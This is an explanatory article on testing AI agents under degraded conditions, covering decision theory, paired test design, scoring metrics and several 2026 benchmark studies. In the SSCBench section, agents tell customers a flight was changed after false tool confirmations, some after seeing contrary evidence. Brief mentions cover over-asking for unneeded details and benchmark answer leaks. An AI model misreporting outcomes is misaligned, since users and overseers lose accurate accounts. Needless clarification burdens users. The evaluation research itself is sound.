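# Testing AI decisions under degraded conditions and incomplete information

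## What is a good decision when information is incomplete?

Testing under degraded conditions is a branch of AI evaluation in which researchers deliberately worsen the conditions of a task and measure how the system's choices change. They delete a fact, break a tool, cut the time, issue contradictory orders or interrupt the work. The systems are mostly language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that answer requests in ordinary language. Many now run as agents, which work in steps, calling tools such as a database or a calculator and seeing the results before taking the next step. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, present complete and tidy problems, while real users' problems are often incomplete or messy.

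Suppose an agent has to schedule door-to-door rides for two vehicles over the shortest total distance. According to its records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40. The operator knows that it must be back by 10:00 today but leaves this out of the request, so an agent that doesn't ask may plan a route that vehicle 1 can't finish in time. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 43 planning tasks of this sort and scored each plan by its loss, from 0 (as good as the best possible plan) to 1 (impossible to carry out). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four models tested, had an average loss of 0.03 when it received every fact at the start. When it had to get the facts by questioning a simulated operator, the average loss of its first plans rose to 0.60, and 58% of them were impossible to carry out, even though it asked about eight questions per task.

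The version with every fact supplied is a clean condition, meaning that the task is fully stated, the inputs are correct and the tools work. The version with hidden facts is a degraded condition, meaning that the testers have deliberately made the information, time, tools, instructions or continuity worse. Incomplete information means that the decider doesn't know some facts that bear on the decision, whether or not anyone could obtain them. This covers both the 10:00 return, which the decider could have learned about by asking one question, and tomorrow's traffic, which nobody could have known.

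### A good decision can end badly

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decider knew or could have found out. The outcome is what happened afterwards. It depends partly on luck, which makes a decision "a bet", as the decision theorist Ward Edwards put it.

People often judge a decision by its outcome, even when they agree that they shouldn't. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose physician chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. The sample was tiny, but later studies also found the effect.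 *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger gap, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, the successful decision had an average rating of 1.66 and the failed one 0.88, even though the failed operation had the lower stated risk of death (2% against 8%).

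Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decider knew can reasonably treat a disaster as some evidence of a bad decision. Someone testing an AI system rarely lacks that knowledge, because the tester wrote the case and can list every fact the system had or could have obtained. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) argues that an answer key made of realised outcomes measures the wrong thing for this reason, and proposes measuring how closely a model's choices follow from its own probabilities and values. This removes the effect of luck, but a decider with absurd beliefs would still score well by acting on them consistently. The measure therefore can't cover all of decision quality as defined here, which also includes what the decider should have found out.

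Conversely, a careless choice can end well. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, records agents that missed an ambiguity in their instructions and happened to pick the less risky reading, which it calls "safety-by-luck". Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck, provided the mix of test cases resembles the mix in real use.

### Expected loss, regret and the value of information

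Write $s$ for the true state of affairs, $a$ for an action, $L(a,s)$ for the loss if the decider does $a$ when $s$ is true, and $p(s)$ for the probability the decider gives to $s$. The expected loss of an action is its average loss, weighted by those probabilities:

$$EL(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,L(a,s)$$

Regret compares an action with the best one for somebody who knew the truth:

$$R(a,s)=L(a,s)-\min_{a'}L(a',s)$$

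The value of information is the amount by which an answer lowers the expected loss, averaged over the answers that might come back. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$:

$$VoI(q)=\min_a EL(a)-\sum_y p(y)\,\min_a EL(a\mid y)$$

A question is worth asking if $VoI(q)$ exceeds its cost. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models, using utility (gains) instead of losses. The model asks the question with the highest net value, and when no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and acts.

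In a hypothetical emergency department, 10% of patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Sending home a patient who is having one carries a loss of 100, and keeping a healthy patient carries a loss of 5. Correct decisions carry no loss. A blood test that is right 90% of the time, for both sick and healthy patients, adds a loss of 1.

Without the test, sending everyone home has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10 per patient, and keeping everyone has an expected loss of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5, so the doctor should keep everyone. If the doctor tests 1,000 patients, 100 of them will have a heart attack, and of these 90 test positive and 10 negative. Of the 900 without a heart attack, 90 test positive and 810 negative. If the doctor keeps only the patients who test positive, the 10 missed heart attacks add a loss of 1,000 and the 90 healthy patients who stay add 450. The average loss is then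 1.45 per patient, or 2.45 including 1 for the test. The information is worth 4.5 − 1.45 = 3.05 per patient, so testing first is better by 2.05 after subtracting 1 for the test.

Ten patients in every 1,000, or 1%, still go home with a heart attack. Sending them home was a good decision, but a reviewer who read only those ten files would conclude that it was a mistake each time.

Confidence alone is a poor guide to when to act. Before any test, the doctor can be 90% sure that a patient is healthy, so a rule of "act once you are 90% sure" would send everyone home, which is the worst of the available policies. Dong and colleagues compared their rule with confidence thresholds and other baselines across several tasks and penalties for asking questions, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The rule depends on the model's probability estimates, so a badly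 calibrated model will compute the wrong value.

A question is useful for a decision only if an answer could change what the decider does next, though it may still serve politeness, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes. Suppose the chance of a heart attack were 50%. A negative result would lower it to 10%, but the doctor should still keep the patient at that level, so the test would be worth nothing. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) turned this into a rule that physicians should withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without testing above a higher one, and test only in between. With the numbers above, testing is worthwhile when the probability of a heart attack is between about 1.7% and 24%.

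Tang and colleagues use a form of regret that needs no probabilities. For each hidden fact, they compare the case where it holds with the case where it doesn't and take the plan whose worse case is best. The loss that remains is the regret of not knowing the fact. In a task about blending candy for profit, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so its regret is zero and an agent gains nothing by asking about it. A fact's regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In the ride-scheduling task, the regret for the 10:00 return is 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records and 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret rises from 0 to 0.141.

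Expected regret also splits into two parts, which helps explain why a decision went wrong. Sending everyone home untested has an expected regret of 10. Of this, 4.5 would remain even with the best untested choice, and only perfect information could remove it. The other 5.5 comes from choosing badly given what the doctor already knew. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated both parts for a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a grid of walls and doors, using a decoder to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity. Reasoning before each move cut the bad-choice part from 0.467 to 0.268 and raised the missing-information part from 0.214 to 0.314. The rise may come from an imprecise decoder, since the whole grid was visible to the model and, after reasoning, the decoder identified the model's exact position only 13% of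 the time on states it had not trained on.

### Act, ask, wait or hand over

The doctor in the example can act at once or order the test. Ordering a test, like asking a question, opening a file or repeating a measurement, is a step whose purpose is to learn. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) calls such steps "epistemic actions", a term it borrows from the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio. These actions also have drawbacks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should seek clarification, counts as drawbacks the interruption of the user and the added latency, which is the time between receiving an input and delivering a decision.

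Waiting is a separate option because the information arrives without anyone asking for it. Suppose a blood sample taken three hours later would be right 99% of the time. The expected loss from its errors would be only 0.145 per patient, so waiting for it is better than testing now as long as the sample and the delay together add less than about 2.3 to that loss. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) finds more generally that delay is better when the options are hard to tell apart and little is lost by waiting. It cites aircraft collision avoidance, where it can be best to withhold advice until it is clearer whether to climb or descend.

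Some options expire while the decider waits. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the expected gain from later information is at least as large as the loss from delay, the decider can decide now only on the options about to expire and leave the rest open. In its stock-ordering example, the cheap supplier closes before the new demand forecast arrives and the expensive one stays open, so the buyer decides on the cheap order now and the expensive one later. A decider that defers a choice also has to return to it. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, describes an agent whose user wanted to keep two options open. The agent could have asked for clarification from day 15, with a deadline on day 22, but it never returned to the matter.

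Finally, the decider can abstain (decline to give a definite answer because the information does not support one) or hand the case to someone better able to decide. After a positive test, the chance of a heart attack is 50%, and keeping the patient has an expected loss of 2.5. Handing the case to a cardiologist who never errs is better if the handover itself adds a loss of less than 2.5. Abstaining without handing the case over still affects the patient, who is left in the waiting room.

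A test that permits only one of these moves can misjudge a system. If the blood test is forbidden, the right policy is to keep everyone, so a doctor who would always keep everyone gets the same score as one who would have tested and brought the loss down to 2.45. *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, the same faulty requests, first without and then with the option to ask clarifying questions. Allowing questions raised success by about 20 percentage points on average on operating-system and database tasks with missing or muddled details. But it lowered success on tasks that ran through external software services, by about 25 points where the wording was ambiguous, partly because models that switched to asking broke the strict message format the tools required or gave up early.

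Tests that reward only caution have the opposite flaw, since a system that always stops would get full marks. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead in one case where it should have held back. In another, the order number was already complete, but the model asked for an account number it did not need.

### What testers damage

Degraded conditions differ in what they damage, and each kind disturbs a different part of the calculation.

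| What is damaged | In the emergency department | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The laboratory returns another patient's result | The test is right less often than the doctor assumes |
| Available facts | The referral letter omits an earlier heart attack | The starting estimate of 10% is too low |
| Time | The doctor has four minutes and the test takes an hour | Testing and waiting become too costly or impossible |
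| Instructions | One superior orders the doctor to keep all chest-pain patients, another to free the beds | The losses of 100 and 5 are themselves in dispute |
| Continuity | The shift changes before the result comes back | The next doctor doesn't know what the last one learned or did |

Missing information and damaged inputs overlap. Tang and colleagues list five reasons why a fact may be missing from the records: nobody ever wrote it down, an accident has just happened, news arrived late, nobody has entered a system update, or the record is wrong. A wrong record is also a damaged input, and it may be harder to deal with than a blank field, which at least shows that something is missing. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) makes a similar distinction for tools. A timeout or an error message is a loud failure, which the agent can read, while a corrupted value of the right type is a quiet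 failure, which the agent has to infer.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) restricts its measurements to natural variation and incidental faults, and excludes adversarial attacks. Unlike a failing sensor, an attacker chooses when to act and looks for the input that does the most harm, so a good average score over accidental faults is weak evidence of how well a system would withstand an attack.

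## How is a degraded test built and scored?

Researchers measure the effect of a degraded condition by running the same task with and without a perturbation, which is a controlled change to one part of the test, such as a deleted fact or a false tool reply. This paired design lets them attribute the difference in score to the perturbation. The degraded score alone is hard to interpret, because a low score may only mean that the tasks were hard.

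### Building the pair

In the ride-scheduling task, the clean request includes vehicle 1's 10:00 return and the degraded one leaves it out. Both versions use the same records, tools, time limit and scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop). If the tester also took away the agent's distance calculator, nobody could tell which change had made the plan worse.

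The tester needs clean tasks that the agent can usually solve, because a task the agent already fails can't show a drop in its score. Tests that only rank agents call for harder tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that tasks with past pass rates of 30–70% are enough to rank agents reliably, which cuts the number of tasks by 44–70%. But small task sets predicted absolute scores much less reliably than rankings, so they are less suited to measuring a drop, which is the difference between two absolute scores.

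Keeping only the tasks that an agent solved in a single clean run can produce a false drop in its score. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task. A tester runs 100 tasks once, keeps the 60 that the agent solved and runs those again in the degraded condition. Even if the degradation does no harm, the agent will solve only about 36 of them, and its score will seem to fall from 100% to 60%. To avoid this, the tester can rerun the clean version of the chosen tasks and compare the degraded runs only with those new runs.

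The agent must also still be able to succeed. It can recover the 10:00 return if it can question a simulated user, a language model that plays the person the agent serves. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to confirm that only one input changed and that at least one route to success remains.

Some perturbations change the right answer. If the operator can supply the missing return time, the agent should ask for it before planning, and a grader that accepts only an immediate plan would mark this correct behaviour as a failure. If nobody can supply it, the agent should abstain or choose the plan with the best worst case. If the tester only rewords the request, the right answer stays the same.

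### Repeating and comparing the runs

Agents often succeed at a task in one run and fail it in another under identical conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 software tasks. Each agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of configurations finished their task in some runs but not others. A tester who runs each condition once can therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the perturbation.

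Repeating test runs is expensive. GAIA is a benchmark of 165 questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and Ndzomga puts the median cost of one run through it at $140. Five clean and five degraded runs would cost about $1,400 per agent.

Pairing also affects the statistics. Suppose the tester runs $n$ tasks once in each condition. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that the agent solves only when clean, and $c$ the number that it solves only when degraded. The drop is then

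$$\frac{b-c}{n}$$

*FutureBench* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to compare different prompts on the same questions. With 100 tasks, a drop of 6 points can come from $b=6$ and $c=0$, or from $b=16$ and $c=10$. If the perturbation had no effect, each task whose result changed would be equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. This would happen about 3% of the time for 6 against 0, and 33% for 16 against 10, so only the first is good evidence of an effect. When there are several runs per task, the tester can compare success rates task by task. *evalci* (2026), a statistics library, includes a test that randomly flips the sign of each task's difference to see how large an average difference chance would produce.

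### Measuring the drop

Write $C$ for the clean score and $P$ for the degraded score. The two common measures are

$$\text{absolute drop}=C-P \qquad\qquad \text{relative degradation}=\frac{C-P}{C}$$

Relative degradation is the share of its clean score, $C$, that an agent loses. Xu and colleagues divide by $C$ so that weak agents don't look robust simply because they have less to lose. This only partly solves the problem, as an example with two invented agents shows.

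| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 80 | 40 |
| Degraded score | 60 | 34 |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 6 points |
| Relative degradation | 25% | 15% |

Agent B looks more robust on both measures, but agent A still solves 26 more tasks out of 100 in the degraded condition. Agent A may not be more fragile, either. Suppose 40 of the tasks are easy, and each agent solves all 40 when clean and 34 when degraded. Agent A also solves 40 harder tasks when clean and 26 of them when degraded. The agents are then equally robust on the easy tasks, each with a relative degradation of 15%. Agent A's overall figure is higher only because it can also solve harder tasks, where the perturbation does more damage. A tester can detect this by comparing the agents on the tasks that both solve when clean, and should in any case report each agent's raw clean and degraded scores.

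Ratios are even less helpful for losses, which can start close to 0. On Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss rose twentyfold to 0.60. A twentyfold rise from 0.01 would reach only 0.20, which is much less serious.

### One success or all successes

An average success rate of 60% could come from an agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100, or from one that solves every task 60% of the time. Two measures distinguish these agents. For a task with success probability $p$, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed, $p^k$. With five runs, the first agent scores 60% on both measures, while the second scores 99% on pass@k and 8% on pass^k.

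Testers don't know $p$, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. If the agent makes $r$ runs at a task and $s$ of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k:\ 1-\binom{r-s}{k}\Big/\binom{r}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k:\ \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{r}{k}$$

Here $\binom{r}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $r$ runs. The tester then averages each estimate over all tasks.

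Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five. If the model had had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%, so its successes were concentrated in tasks it solved repeatedly.

Whether to measure success in at least one run or in all runs depends on how the system will be used. Success in at least one run matters when someone can check each attempt and keep a good one, as with code that has automatic tests. Success in all runs is more informative for an agent that issues refunds unattended, because it has to get each refund right the first time.

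### Scoring confidence

An agent that fails more often under degraded conditions does less harm if its confidence also falls, because the user then knows when to check its work or hand the case to someone else. For each task $i$, $c_i$ is the agent's confidence, between 0 and 1, that it did the task correctly, and $y_i$ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual success rate. The tester sorts the $N$ tasks into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence $\bar c_b$ with the success rate $\bar y_b$ in each group of $n_b$ tasks:

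$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert$$

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two properties, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose agent A reports 80% confidence on every task in both conditions. Its calibration error rises from 0 in the clean condition to 0.20 in the degraded condition, and its Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.28. Its discrimination is 0.5 in both, since the user can't use a constant confidence level to decide which tasks to check. If the agent instead reported 95% on each of its 60 degraded successes and 30% on each of its 40 failures, its calibration error would still be 0.15, but its discrimination would be perfect,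 and a user who checked every task with reported confidence below 50% would catch all the failures.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University include measures of this kind among twelve metrics across four dimensions. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result in repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
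| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults; under changed data formats and tool interfaces; under paraphrased requests |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; mildness of the violations that occur |

Rabanser and colleagues presented the final version at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on GAIA and on τ-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an airline's agent to book, change or cancel flights. The study uses 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. In separate runs, the team introduced tool faults, changed the format of dates and field names, or replaced the request with one of five paraphrases.

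Each robustness metric is the degraded accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{degraded}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}},\,1\right)$$

Fault robustness is 1 minus the relative degradation, so it can also make weak agents look better than they are. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but has a perfect fault robustness of 1.00.

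#### An error in the consistency formula

Outcome consistency is meant to be 1 when all runs of a task have the same result and 0 when half succeed and half fail. The version from February 2026 divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But it used the sample variance, which for $K$ runs with success rate $\hat p$ is $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat p(1-\hat p)$, and divided it by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Whenever the results were mixed, the success rate cancelled out:

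$$1-\frac{K}{K-1}=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With five runs, a task with four successes and a task with three both scored −0.25, which the software raised to 0. The metric had become the share of tasks with unanimous results. An older Princeton dashboard page, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, is consistent with this. It lists an outcome consistency of 0.538 on τ-bench, which is 14 out of 26 tasks.

Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version gives each task a score of

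$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

and averages these scores over all tasks. Four successes in five now score 0.36 and three in five score 0.04. The result still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time purely by chance will average 0.2 with five runs per task but 0.1 with ten, because its observed success rate tends to stray further from one half when there are fewer runs. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs therefore aren't comparable. The metric also rewards consistent failure. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent with 71.1% accuracy. This may be part of the reason why smaller models in the study were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

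#### What the study found

Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The study calculates overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety because averaging could hide rare but severe harm. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast comes from the metrics, since a weak agent can score near 1 on robustness and so have little room to improve.

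Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents repeated the same mix of actions more reliably than the same order of actions. Results also depended on the task. GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, according to its page on Princeton's *Agent* site. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench.

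Fault robustness was high, between 0.81 and 1.00, with perfect scores for eight of the 15 agents, but the test was mild. It used fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool or system fail or return false data. The software triggered a fault in each call with probability 0.2. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and passed the failure on to the agent only if every retry failed. Failures therefore reached the agent in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, and a task with ten calls had an 81% chance of including none. About 90% of the faults were timeouts or explicit errors, and none was a plausible false value in a well-formed reply.

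Paraphrasing had a larger effect, with scores between 0.76 and 0.96. The paraphrases imitated casual typing, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and minor typos. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a completely different web search, while an airline agent has only a few valid actions. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but do worse when a request is reworded. The comparison is uneven, though, because every run in the paraphrase condition had an altered request, while many runs in the fault condition probably had no visible fault.

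Before the final version, Princeton also blocked three ways an agent could get the GAIA answers. One file the agent could open contained the correct answer, some file paths included the benchmark's name, and public websites hosted copies of the benchmark. Such leaks can inflate clean scores and also hide degradation, because an agent that copies the answer may not need the broken tool.

### When the contrary evidence arrives

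A plausible false value is harder to score than a timeout, because the agent may have had no reason to doubt it. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline's agent to change a reservation. The tool reports success, but the testers have blocked the update. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and checks the reservation only afterwards. In another, it sees the unchanged reservation first and still says the flight has changed. Both statements are false, but the agent had contrary evidence before making the claim only in the second run.

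He and colleagues define three moments in a run:

- $T_E$ is the first step by which the agent can see enough evidence to contradict the false reply.
- $T_S$ is the first step after the false reply at which the agent uses the affected fact, whether correctly or not.
- $T_U$ is the first step at which the agent treats the false value as true.

Evidence is early if it appears before $T_S$ ($T_E<T_S$), late if it appears after $T_S$, and absent if it never appears. The main comparison uses $T_S$ because it is also defined in runs where the agent isn't fooled. Evidence counts only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concerns the same item and request, and hasn't been altered by the testers. Together with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to contradict the reply. Using a doubtful value only to check it doesn't count as relying on it.

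The study covers five model configurations, four kinds of fault and 1,191 faulted runs in the airline and retail parts of τ-bench. A model received a faulted task only after it had solved the clean version. For each of the 120 cases, the testers recorded a way for an agent to see the contrary evidence before using the false fact.

The agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of the 141 blocked-update runs in the main analysis (72%). It saw contrary evidence before first using the fact in 17 of those 101 runs, only afterwards in 27, and never in 57. So it relied on the confirmation despite earlier contrary evidence in only 12% of the 141 runs.

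An agent that relies on a false tool reply makes a bad decision in the full sense only if it could see contrary evidence before it acted. Otherwise, its possible mistake was not checking the reply, and whether it should have checked depends on the value of information. If one confirmation in 1,000 is false and misinforming the customer causes a loss of 100, reading the reservation back is worth 0.1 per request. The agent should do it only if the extra step causes a smaller loss than that. A test that makes every confirmation false can't show whether an agent checks too rarely for ordinary use.

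The models differed in how often they checked. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before using the fact in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation in only one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the unchanged reservation and relied on the confirmation in all 30 of its runs, so we can't tell how it would have responded to the evidence. In 115 matched pairs of runs, removing an interface cue to read the reservation back cut the number of runs in which the agent saw the unchanged reservation before using the fact from 54 to 0. The number in which it relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to 115.

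Agents sometimes relied on false data even when the evidence of the error was available immediately. In another kind of fault, the testers changed the return date of a round trip so that it came before the outbound flight. The same tool reply contained the outbound date, but the agents relied on the false return date in all 149 runs.

Agents sometimes corrected themselves later. In 26 of the 27 blocked-update runs with late evidence, the agent no longer endorsed the false confirmation at the end, though it had not necessarily undone any earlier harm. In the 17 runs where the agent relied on the confirmation despite early evidence, it still endorsed the confirmation at the end in 14. It is difficult to detect automatically when an agent first relies on the false value. The best method tested found the exact step in only 45 of 88 runs.

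## What do noisy inputs and failing tools do to performance?

In the broadest tests, noisy inputs and failing tools reduce agents' scores by an average of a fifth to a quarter compared with clean conditions. Some agents lose almost nothing and others lose half their score, depending on the model, the task and the kind of noise or failure.

### Twelve ways to damage an input

*AgentPerturb*, from October 2026, compares the most kinds of damaged input. Xu and colleagues damaged four things an agent reads: the user's request, the procedures it must follow, the context carried over from earlier conversation, and the descriptions of its tools. They damaged each by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or inserting incorrect information, which gives twelve combinations. They illustrate all twelve with a programming task.

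| | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | No word on how long to keep stored data | An earlier, unrelated request | The wrong version of the code to change |
| Procedures | No mention of a required approval | An obsolete review process beside the current one | "Merge before test" |
| Carried-over context | No trace of the earlier error report | Discussion of another project | A setting attributed to the wrong module |
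| Tool description | A required argument left out | Several names for one operation | A hyphen in a tool's name instead of an underscore |

The team applied every combination to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents has long assignments from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, which are scored with partial credit. Toolathlon has multi-step tasks in ordinary software applications, which earn credit only if fully completed. All ten models did worse on both benchmarks.

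| Model | APEX-Agents: clean | Degraded | Share lost | Toolathlon: clean | Degraded | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
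| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan 3 High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Models with the same clean score can lose very different amounts under degraded conditions. On APEX-Agents, Qwen3.8 Max has the same clean score as Hunyuan 3 High, 64.0, but loses almost three times as much. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 all score 32.0 on clean Toolathlon and lose 12%, 25% and 28%. A buyer who chose between the two DeepSeek models by their clean APEX-Agents scores would take Flash, and get 47.0 under degraded conditions instead of 80.3. Kimi K3 has the smallest loss on APEX-Agents, but its degraded score is still below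 that of Flash.

The decimal places make these figures look more certain than they are. Each model attempted each clean task once, and all twelve comparisons for a task use that one run. If Flash had a lucky clean run, every comparison overstates its loss. Toolathlon scores cover only 25 tasks, so Qwen3.8 Max's clean score of 12.0 means it solved three. Those 25 were the tasks, out of 79, whose runs had all finished within the computing budget. All ten models also used the same scaffold, Codex CLI, and a different one might change their order.

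General capability predicts robustness only weakly. Xu and colleagues compared how much performance each model lost with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. More capable models tended to lose less, and the top three (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) lost less than half as much as the others on average. But with only ten models, the correlation wasn't statistically significant on either benchmark. A model's robustness on one benchmark was almost unrelated to its robustness on the other.

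The most harmful kind of damage also differed between the two benchmarks. Across the five models with detailed results on both, damaged procedures and redundant information lowered performance most on APEX-Agents, and several combinations did similar harm. On Toolathlon, information missing from the user's request, where the agent has to notice the gap and ask, did far more harm than any other combination. Xu and colleagues conclude that the place of the damage matters more than its kind, because perturbations of the same input tended to hurt the same tasks. The evidence for this is thin, since the average correlation was 0.45 for perturbations of the same input, 0.37 for those of the same kind and 0.39 for those that shared neither.

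Damaged inputs can make a model use more tokens (the units of text it processes) even when it succeeds, which success rates don't measure. Hunyuan 3 High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when an input was damaged. The median was about the same, so the increase came from a few very long runs, some of which resembled loops.

### Do agents question what they read?

Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed a degraded task after solving the clean version. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned a possible problem. It briefly expressed doubt in two, and in the last it identified a problem and gave up without asking the user. It did not raise the possibility in any run that an instruction or a tool's output had been altered. Its most common mistake, made in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the answer.

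In one task, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add for the buyer. The formula multiplies the target's earnings by the difference between the buyer's valuation multiple and the multiple paid for the target. The testers deleted the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from the agent's notes, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The right answer was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million. The agent instead calculated 4.5 × 466 = $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

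All 30 runs were failures, so they can't show how often agents detect damage and recover from it. They also come from the model whose performance fell most on APEX-Agents, so other models may be more likely to detect damage.

A small comparison of tool perturbations suggests that performance drops more when the agent gets no sign of the problem. For Hunyuan 3 High, rewriting a tool's description (for instance, to claim that a file reader works only on certain file types) reduced successes by a net 4 in 19 runs. Removing a tool reduced them by 1 in 19, and adding a fake one reduced them by 1 in 23. An agent that tries to use a missing tool finds out immediately, but a false description never produces an error message.

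### Studies that disagree about failing tools

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped well with tool faults, although few faults reached their agents. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) also found small effects when testing Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 simulated tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. With faults set to affect 17.5% of tool calls, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies and 93.75% with rate limits (refusals because of too many calls). Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is only four runs.

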